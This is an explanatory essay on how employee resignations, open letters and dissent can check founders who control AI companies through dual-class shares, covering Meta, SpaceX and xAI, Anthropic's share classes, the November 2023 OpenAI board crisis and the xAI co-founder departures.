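# Employee exit and dissent as a check on founder-controlled AI companies

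## Who can overrule the founder of an AI company?

A company is under founder control when one founder or a small group of founders holds enough votes to choose the board and win any shareholder vote. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI systems are under founder control or close to it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned his AI company xAI since February 2026. At Anthropic, seven co-founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders cannot vote these people out, but the researchers and engineers who build the systems can quit, object, or make public what they know. Employee leverage is the pressure that staff can put on an owner in these ways.

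Courts, creditors, customers and governments can constrain a controlling founder without needing his votes, so it is wrong to describe employees' leverage as the one remaining check on him, as people sometimes do. How far each of them can go depends partly on how the founder holds his control, usually through share classes.

### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

Most companies give every share one vote. A dual-class company has two kinds of voting stock, one with many more votes per share, and the founder keeps most of that kind. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 15 with ten votes each, and the public owns 85 with one vote each. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, about 64%, with 15% of the equity. At this ten-to-one ratio, a founder who holds all the high-vote stock has a majority of the votes if that stock makes up more than one-eleventh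 of all shares.

This founder can still lose control if the company raises money by selling new one-vote shares, because the public's votes grow and his do not. After 65 more shares, each side has 150 votes. A founder whose company needs a great deal of capital therefore faces this risk unless the company sells non-voting shares.

### Who holds the votes

Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026). According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, his holding companies had 315.8 million Class B shares on 20 October 2026, each with ten votes, which gave them 56.1% of all votes. That day they approved a new class of non-voting stock, Class C, by written consent. No other shareholder's approval was necessary. Meta told its remaining investors that it would hold no meeting on the matter and asked them not to send in proxies. Zuckerberg is also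 chairman and chief executive, so he runs the company day to day.

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Fortune (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at roughly 82.4%. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the public's Class A shares. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk owns most of the Class B stock, and a group of fund overseers wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. In Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the Harvard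 law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal clause "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

In early 2024, Musk asked for less control over Tesla, his car company, than the SpaceX terms give him. He wanted about 25% of the votes, which he described as enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned". *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) compares this remark with the SpaceX terms.

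The founders of Meta and SpaceX control the votes and also make the decisions themselves, but Alphabet, the parent of Google, separates these powers. Larry Page owns about 3% of Alphabet and controls roughly 30% of its votes, according to *Why Silicon Valley is really talking about fleeing California*. He and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, together hold a majority, so they can replace the management. But they gave up their executive posts in 2019, and a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. An Alphabet researcher who objects to a project argues with managers who answer to someone else, whereas at SpaceX Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

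Anthropic's arrangement is stranger. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, recounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes several classes of stock with different powers:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board through its Class T stock.
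- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
- Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on certain limited matters.

Formally, the founders win ordinary shareholder votes but do not choose most of the board. It is harder to say how independent of them the trust can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If that reading is right, Anthropic's employees have a formal power that employees at Meta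 and SpaceX lack. They could protect the trust from the founders by withholding their votes, but they could not outvote the founders on their own. The founders' control lapses once the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

OpenAI has no controlling founder. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has no block of votes that would let him overrule the board, so the board can lawfully dismiss him. This makes OpenAI a useful comparison for the other companies.

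### Which checks a controlling founder can defeat

Directors who owe their seats to a founder seldom remove him, and at SpaceX they cannot. Because one person holds more than half the votes, SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have a majority of independent directors. Directors can still bargain with a founder, as Meta's did. According to court papers described in Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, Zuckerberg first asked in August 2026 for a pay package and a distribution of Class C stock at twenty to one, which a special committee of three directors called "excessive". The resulting plan gave one new share for each old one and tied later distributions to very high stock-price targets. The committee got better terms but did not stop the plan, and the shareholders who later sued say that Zuckerberg "bullied"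 it by threatening to block any new issue of voting shares.

Founders can defeat shareholder votes even more easily. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal on the dual-class structure received 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Most of the votes against were presumably Zuckerberg's. Meta reported that shares with about 92% of the voting power took part. If he voted his whole block against the proposal, roughly three-quarters of everybody else's votes went in favour. This has to be estimated because a proposal to publish results by share class also failed. SpaceX has made it hard even to submit a proposal. A shareholder or group must hold 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for at least six months, and must canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes.

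A hostile takeover, in which a buyer bypasses management and offers to buy shares directly from investors, fails for the same reason. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus, a bidder who bought every Class A share would have less than 12% of the votes. The bidder also generally couldn't buy the high-vote Class B shares and keep their extra votes, because those shares turn into Class A when their owner sells them to an outsider.

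Lawsuits can limit a founder's otherwise almost absolute control, at least in Delaware, where Meta and many other large American companies are incorporated. A week after the written consent, two union funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the whole board in the Delaware Court of Chancery, arguing that the Class C plan was unfair to ordinary shareholders. Meta had announced in October that it would raise $97.5 billion in equity, partly by selling the new shares. By 19 November it had paused the share issue while it fought the suit, with a hearing due in April 2027, according to *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界 of a report in The Information. The plaintiffs had no hope of winning a vote, but they had delayed a plan that 56% of the votes had approved. They may still lose, though the same court had recently blocked a restructuring meant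 to preserve the founders' control of the internet company Cloudflare, a ruling now open to immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

Founders can weaken this check by changing the law that applies to them. CNBC (2025) reported that in March 2025, while Meta was considering leaving Delaware, the state's legislators advanced a bill to narrow shareholders' rights to sue. SpaceX has gone further by placing itself under Texas law. Only holders of at least 3% of its shares can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. Its bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials, and send most disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration. SpaceX concedes in its prospectus that courts have not tested some of these rules. In TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), the law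 scholar Ann Lipton said that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit".

Lenders can constrain a founder without holding any votes. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of March 2026, including a $20 billion bridge loan (temporary finance, to be replaced by something longer) due in September 2027. Its creditors already restrict its ability to pay dividends, and if it could not repay them, Musk's shares would not help him. But lenders have little reason to care how xAI tests a model as long as they are repaid.

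New investors have a weaker hold. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) argues from Meta's own projections that the company would need that much outside money as soon as autumn 2026. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary voting stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Non-voting Class C shares remove even that distant limit, and their buyers can influence Zuckerberg only through the price they are willing to pay.

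Customers and suppliers can matter more than shareholders. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (May 2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a rival AI developer is one of Musk's most important customers. Anthropic in turn depends on Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, offers financing for that equipment and, as Zinner reports, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

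Regulators can also overrule a founder who controls the shareholder vote, and the new state and EU laws on advanced AI apply to controlled companies as they do to others. A founder's main defence is to lobby or move. The Meta plaintiffs say that Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over a proposed wealth tax, but they call the threat empty because the tax would cover anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026.

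### What is left for employees

A controlling founder can override the board, outvote other shareholders and block a takeover bid. He can also weaken shareholder lawsuits by incorporating in the right state, but lenders, customers and regulators still constrain him. These outsiders mostly act on financial concerns or breaches of law, often after the event. If a founder lawfully decided to release a model early or halve a safety team's computing budget, few outsiders would know in time to object, and fewer would have standing to do so. The case for employee leverage rests on this narrower set of decisions, because his staff would know about them and he would need many of them to carry them out.

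An employee who disagrees with such a decision has several courses open:

- Exit is leaving the company, or credibly threatening to. A researcher resigns and joins a competitor.
- Voice is objecting while still employed, inside the company or in public. An engineer tells the chief executive at a staff meeting that the model is not ready.
- Refusal is staying employed but declining a particular task or project. A programmer asks for other work rather than help with a weapons contract.
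- A leak is passing confidential information to the press or other outsiders without permission. Someone sends a reporter an internal memo about the release date.
- Whistleblowing is reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, sometimes with legal protection against retaliation. A tester informs a regulator that the company concealed a failed safety test.

In practice these categories overlap. A resignation letter that circulates among colleagues before the employee leaves is both exit and voice. Sending a memo to a newspaper can be a leak, while sending the same memo to a regulator can be whistleblowing, and the difference may greatly affect what the company can lawfully do to the sender.

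## How can a threat to quit constrain an owner?

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and complain (voice). Departures show management that something is wrong, while complaints also explain what it is. A wave of resignations without stated reasons is hard for an owner to interpret, because researchers also leave for money or out of boredom.

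Hirschman thought that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But he also saw that easy exit can leave an organisation with fewer people who complain. He gave the example of a publicly funded school whose teaching declines. The parents who care most about quality notice first and move their children to private schools. These parents would also have complained most effectively. The school loses them as critics but doesn't lose enough money to make it change, so the teaching stays bad.

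If the researchers at an AI company who worry most about a product are also the quickest to find other jobs, each resignation leaves behind a more compliant staff, and an owner may be glad to see the critics go. Hirschman noticed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. He wrote that the region's generous right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

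He later qualified this view. In a 1993 article he examined East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest for reform in the streets. Exit prompted voice in this case, probably because the departures were so numerous and visible. If so, a researcher who resigns quietly weakens the remaining dissenters, while several hundred who announce that they are about to leave may strengthen them.

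Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, can delay exit and give complaints time to work. Later writers on employment found this too optimistic. Managers may treat criticism as disloyalty, so the most devoted employees sometimes keep quiet.

### Why an owner needs his staff to cooperate

Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that no ruler has power of his own. On his account, a ruler gets power from other people, who accept his authority, work for him, lend him their skills and knowledge, and punish those who disobey. If enough of them stop, his orders have no effect. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin calls this a "consent theory of power" and quotes Sharp's earlier statement that "Obedience is at the heart of political power."

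Sharp counted a ruler's paid "helpers" among the people whose consent matters. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* he wrote that a ruler grows weaker roughly in proportion to the sources of power that people withhold. A founder of an AI company also depends on paid helpers. With 82% of the votes at SpaceX, Musk can order a new model, but engineers still have to design and train it.

Sharp was writing about governments, and a founder is in a stronger position than a dictator in some ways and a weaker one in others. A founder can replace staff more easily than a dictator can replace a population, and can offer new hires a great deal of money. He also keeps the computers, the money and the trained models when people leave. But he can't imprison people for refusing to work, and an engineer who quits may strengthen a competitor the following week. Sharp's theory gives good reason to expect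 that staff have some leverage, but how much depends on how badly the owner needs those particular people.

### Are AI researchers unusually hard to replace?

*Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary published by Brookings, the American policy institute, argues from supply and demand that AI researchers are hard to replace. Its author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. At an ordinary technology company, thousands of people could do most of the jobs. Work at an AI laboratory is closer to science, often calls for doctoral-level training, and involves clusters of chips larger than anyone has managed before. An accomplished technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author accepted that the number had since grown but thought that few people could push the frontier further. He or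 she also reported that standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year.

The second part of the argument is that researchers work closest to the technology, so they may see a flaw before their managers do and know which remedies would help. They can also act faster than a legislature. The author suspected that researchers care more about risks than their leaders do, because they have less pride invested in past decisions and less reason to put the share price above all else.

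The argument from scarcity is the stronger of the two, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the author drew. If 100 people really had the essential knowledge, the eight AI developers that the commentary names would have had about a dozen each. A dozen people could do enormous damage by leaving together, but an owner could also afford to make them very rich. Scarce workers can use their bargaining power to ask for higher pay, and the theory doesn't show that they will use it to push for safety instead.

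The claim that researchers care more than their leaders is weaker still, because many researchers also own shares in the company. The author's evidence was mostly conversations with staff and executives, along with a list of past protests. Brookings also lists some limits. A single employee may be unable to stop a release, leaders control the budgets for training, and when someone resigns in frustration, someone else takes the job, "often with similar ideas". The author still called these workers society's "first line of defense and its last", which overlooks the courts, lenders and regulators.

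### When giving in is cheaper than refusing

A threat to quit is likely to move an owner only under certain conditions:

- The staff are costly to replace.
- They have an outside option, which means a good job or venture to go to. Otherwise the owner will assume that they are bluffing.
- Enough of them act together to do serious damage.
- Their demand is clear, so that the owner knows what would persuade them to stay.
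- Yielding costs the owner less than losing them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and 300 of them threaten to leave unless the owner postpones a new model by one month for more safety tests. If they left and their replacements all arrived nine months later, the company would lose 300 × 9 = 2,700 researcher-months of work. The full staff does 1,000 researcher-months of work each month, so the company would fall 2.7 months behind.

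If the owner minds a month's delay equally whatever causes it, he should accept the one-month postponement, since refusing it would delay him by 2.7 months. If the staff had asked for a four-month postponement, he should have let them quit. The same comparison works for demands unrelated to timing. If each month of delay costs $200 million, losing the staff costs $540 million, and the owner would do better to give up a contract worth $400 million than to lose them.

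The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Delay if the staff leave | Should the owner accept a one-month postponement? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 leave, and all replacements arrive after nine months | 2.7 months | Yes |
| Replacements arrive steadily over the nine months | 1.35 months | Yes, narrowly |
| Only 100 of the 300 actually leave | 0.9 months | No |
| Output grows with the square root of the number of researchers | About 1.5 months | Yes |
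| The main project stops until ten specialists among them are replaced | 9 months | Yes |

The square-root case represents a company where computing power limits progress more than labour does, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. AI systems able to do the departed researchers' work would reduce the delay further. The last case shows why Sharp's rule of rough proportion can fail at an AI company, where ten people may matter more than the other 290. None of the cases includes the benefit to a competitor that hires the leavers, which would increase the owner's loss from refusing.

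The owner also has to guess whether the staff mean it. Call the cost of conceding *C* and the cost of losing the staff *L*. Let *q* be the probability that they leave if he refuses, and *r* the probability that they leave even if he agrees. Conceding makes sense when

*C* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*.

With *L* at 2.7 months, *q* at 80% and *r* at 10%, the right-hand side is 1.89 months, and the owner should accept the one-month postponement. If he thinks *q* is only 40%, the right-hand side falls to 0.81 months and he should refuse. A good outside option helps the staff by raising *q*, and a clear demand helps them by lowering *r*. A lower *r* helps because an owner has little reason to make concessions to people who may leave anyway.

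Founder control matters most for *C*. An owner may fear that one concession will invite others, or he may care about a project for reasons other than profit. A chief executive who accepted a $540 million loss to avoid a $200 million concession would have to explain the decision to the board, but a founder with most of the votes can decide that getting his way is worth the extra $340 million.

### Why each person waits for the others

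In the example, one researcher's departure sets the company back 0.009 months, or about six and a half hours. No owner would postpone a model by a month to prevent that. Conceding would cause the shorter delay only if he expected at least 112 departures. A researcher who quits alone gives up a job and perhaps unvested shares without changing the owner's decision.

People who all agree with a demand may still stay silent because nobody wants to go first, even if each would join if sure of the others. Sharp saw the same weakness in populations under a dictator. If they have no independent organisation, he wrote, a unified ruling group can deal with them "one by one". He therefore gave great weight to unions, churches, professional associations and other bodies through which people can act together. Employees at AI companies mostly lack an equivalent. OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees in 2026,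 has no recognised union, and its staff have had to improvise with open letters.

A public count of signatures can solve much of this problem. Suppose that 50 of the 300 researchers would sign a letter whatever anyone else did. Another 100 would sign once they saw 50 names, and the last 150 once they saw 150. If the signatures stay secret, only the first 50 sign and the owner can safely ignore them. If everyone can see the total, it rises from 50 to 150 and then to 300. Signing is also a smaller sacrifice than quitting, because the signatories promise to leave only if the owner refuses their demands.

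This process is fragile. If only 40 people were willing to go first, the second group, which was waiting for 50 names, would not sign, and the count would stop at 40. An owner who finds out early can try to prevent the chain from starting by transferring or dismissing the first few signatories. A public total also does little to prevent free riding, since an employee who expects the letter to succeed without him can benefit without taking the risk.

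The number of signatures also does not measure conviction very well. Once most of a department has signed, refusing becomes conspicuous, and some people will sign to avoid trouble. An owner estimating how many would really leave has to lower the count to allow for this.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The clearest test of these ideas took place over five days at OpenAI, which a nonprofit board then controlled. The board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning.

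On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman during a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", and gave the staff few details. Much more came out in spring 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. RTÉ reported Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a milder account, in which he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Fortune (2023) repeated a report, based on anonymous sources, that he and Altman also disagreed about how fast to sell the technology and how to reduce its potential harm.

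Brockman resigned within hours, followed by three senior researchers. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she and other executives were soon pressing for Altman's return. Investors, who had a great deal at stake, pressed for it too. The dismissal had put in doubt a share sale that the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead. The sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees turn some of their shares into cash.

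Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman and then chose another chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had done the legal work for a subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News reported that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or xAI.

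On Monday 20 November the employees published their letter, which made a clear demand and cited a well-documented outside option. They called on all the current directors to appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for the Microsoft subsidiary "imminently", and they said Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces these passages.

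The number of signatures then grew publicly, from about 500 at the outset to more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

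The remaining directors held out for another day, then agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back. He returned on 22 November. The staff did not get everything they wanted. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report of their findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

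The best evidence of how much Microsoft's offer contributed is Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial, reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. She said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage. She was explaining her own defeat and may have preferred to blame a large company. Still, the order of events fits her account. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) puts Microsoft's offer to employ the whole staff before Altman's return, which came a few days after his dismissal.

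Toner also said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors had a duty to that mission and not to investors. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who believed this would have had little reason to give in to a threat to ruin the company. But after Microsoft's offer, if the board refused, the staff would continue much the same work inside a commercial company, beyond the nonprofit's control, and the board would have lost OpenAI without slowing that work.

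Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have quit. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", and they never had to decide. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The share sale, which went ahead after his return, gave them another reason to sign. Money, loyalty to Altman and belief in the company's work all favored signing that weekend, so the letter is weak evidence of what the staff would have done if their principles had conflicted with their financial interests. Murati worked to bring Altman back, but she later testified that he had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth.

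Even so, the episode shows that employees can defeat people who hold every formal power over a company. The blog Bayesian Investor cited it in June 2026 as a sign of staff's "significant influence on management". But the episode is much weaker evidence that employees restrain the people who lead AI companies. The directors alone had the legal authority to remove the chief executive, whom they did not trust. When they dismissed him, the staff forced them to take him back, without having seen most of the evidence behind the decision.

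Employees protesting against Musk or Zuckerberg would have far less help than OpenAI's staff had. OpenAI's senior executives wanted the letter to succeed, but those at SpaceX or Meta would work for the man it was aimed at and would have good reason to discourage signatures. Rival companies might offer jobs, as Microsoft did, but investors would be unlikely to press a founder they cannot outvote. Staff could not expect to remove him either, so they would have to ask him to change a particular decision, and he alone would judge whether keeping them was worth the change.

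## What did the departures from xAI change?

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven other people, many of them from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or OpenAI. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026. If exit can restrain a founder who holds most of the votes, these departures should have had some visible effect. They are an imperfect test, though, because Musk pushed out some of the eleven, and the others do not seem to have asked him for anything in return for staying.

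### Who left, and when

Four of xAI's 11 co-founders left before SpaceX bought the company on 2 February 2026, and the other seven left within eight weeks of the purchase. Most of the dates below come from Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

| Co-founder | Left | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic, infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Went to OpenAI |
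| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Reason unclear |
| Igor Babuschkin, chief engineer | August 2025 | Started an investment firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Had Lyme disease; became an informal adviser |
| Tony Wu, reasoning | 10 February 2026 | Announced it himself, on friendly terms |
| Jimmy Ba, research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Announced it himself, on friendly terms |
| Toby Pohlen, Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | Left weeks after taking over the project |
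| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Reportedly pushed out |
| Guodong Zhang, image generation | 12 March 2026 | Left after Musk took away his main duties |
| Manuel Kroiss, pretraining | March 2026 | Reason unclear |
| Ross Nordeen, operations | 27 March 2026 | Reason unclear |

SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The price made many employees richer just as they were deciding whether to stay.

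Lower-ranking employees left too. Besides the co-founders, The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok, xAI's family of AI models, and left between the purchase and about May. Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI developer, hired some of them. In November the company laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The Chinese business site 钛媒体 reported in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* that a few employees stayed to keep the tool running while the company moved its resources to coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot.

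### Resignations, dismissals and cases in between

Employees can put pressure on the owner by leaving only if he wanted to keep them. When he lays off 60 people, he has already decided that he can manage without them. So it matters a good deal how many of these departures were resignations, but for most of them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the person resigned.

The Imagine cuts were layoffs. The Information's figure of more than 50 combines layoffs, firings and voluntary departures without giving the share of each. Nothing suggests that Musk forced out the first four co-founders to leave. Wu and Ba presented their departures as their own choice, but Musk wrote the same week that "unfortunately we had to part with some people", without making clear whom he meant.

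Reports conflict on whether Dai and Zhang resigned or were pushed out. The Financial Times described them as pushed out, according to Babu (2026), in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, wrote that they resigned after Musk complained about the company's performance at a staff meeting. Both versions may be accurate. Musk reportedly blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and relieved him of his main duties, and Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving. He formally resigned, but Musk had not been trying to keep him. The Next Web's statement that every co-founder had "chosen to leave" therefore looks too strong.

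Cases like Zhang's may be common at Musk's companies. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk focuses on a problem, he either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit".

The counts add up to roughly 120 people. Musk or his managers initiated at least half of those departures, counting only the Imagine layoffs and the two disputed co-founders. The true share is probably higher, since the 50 include an unknown number of firings. Commentators often call the episode an exodus, which makes it sound more like a protest than the evidence supports.

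### What the leavers said, and what Musk said

The co-founders' public explanations were mostly polite. Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain "a friend of the team". Wu recalled "all those battles we have fought together", as The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reported. Yang came closest to a complaint when he wrote that he had noticed no symptoms of Lyme disease until he pushed himself "hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quoted his post.

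Other staff talked more openly about the workload. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit shortly before the SpaceX purchase, told NBC that he had worked 12-hour days and that the big labs were all "building the exact same thing". Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* includes these remarks and his view that a small AI company could grow faster than a trillion-dollar space company. Babu's summary of the Financial Times report also mentions better offers from rivals and burnout, which it links to Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands. Several people used money from the merger to start their own companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

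Few people cited safety. Two former employees did so anonymously in interviews with The Verge. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and called safety a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safety measures as a kind of censorship. Engineer Devin Kim has also sued xAI, claiming it fired him for raising such concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

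None of the co-founders seems to have criticised Musk's conduct or xAI's safety record on leaving. Babuschkin did discuss safety in his farewell post. He described talking about how to build AI safely over dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and announced that his new firm would support safety research. The post shows that he cares about safety, but not that he left over xAI's handling of it. Ba's reasons would be especially interesting because he led xAI's safety work as well as research, but The Next Web linked his departure to tension over demands for better models. The lack of public criticism is weak evidence either way about whether safety concerns contributed to the departures. Anyone who left in February or March holding SpaceX shares had a good reason not to quarrel in public with the chief executive a few months before the company's stock market listing.

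Musk gave two explanations for the departures that are hard to reconcile. In February he told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, which suggests that xAI had outgrown good people. A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). This implies that the people who left had built it badly.

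Former staff agreed with Musk that xAI's products lagged, but disagreed with him about who was at fault. One complaint was that the company was stuck in a "catch-up phase", releasing nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic did not already have. Musk had chosen the team and set its pace, and Wu, who ran a central part of the research, reported directly to him. Musk therefore seems to share responsibility for the mistakes in the company's original design.

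### What the departures cost him

The clearest loss was Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that could do any office worker's job. On 11 February, the day after Wu and Ba left, Musk reorganised xAI around four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, Imagine and Macrohard. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him telling staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." By mid-March xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard because its leader, Pohlen, had left. By November it had also laid off most of the Imagine team, though not because of a departure.

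xAI also struggled with coding. Its own programmers often used Anthropic's model, Claude, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). In August Musk told the staff of a company he had just bought that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing. That month he also briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, adds that he had shared data in the chat showing the company behind its competitors. So by Musk's own assessment, Grok ranked below Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the second half of 2026.

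The loss of the people who led pretraining, reasoning and research must have slowed work on Grok, but no one has separated that effect from other causes. Grok's coding tools were already weak in March, and Musk pushed out Zhang partly for that reason, so poor results also contributed to the departures. From May onwards, Musk was also renting a large part of his computing power to other companies, which left less for Grok.

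The departures did not prevent SpaceX's stock market listing, although Nolan had warned in February that they might complicate it. SpaceX's prospectus did not mention them. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained to the American securities regulator that investors should have known about the departures and Musk's plan to rebuild. SOC also argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI was still worth what it had paid, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The prospectus did treat Musk as critical, calling him the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success", a passage quoted in Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

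Tesla shareholders were suing Musk over the $2 billion that Tesla had put into xAI in January. The Next Web thought that his admission in March strengthened their case.

The larger change is that Musk now makes most of his AI money by selling computing power, which doesn't require good AI researchers. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X, lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Anthropic has since expanded its contract for SpaceX's computing power and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which was due in December. Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month from October. Together, that is about $12 billion a quarter, nearly fifteen times the unit's first-quarter revenue.

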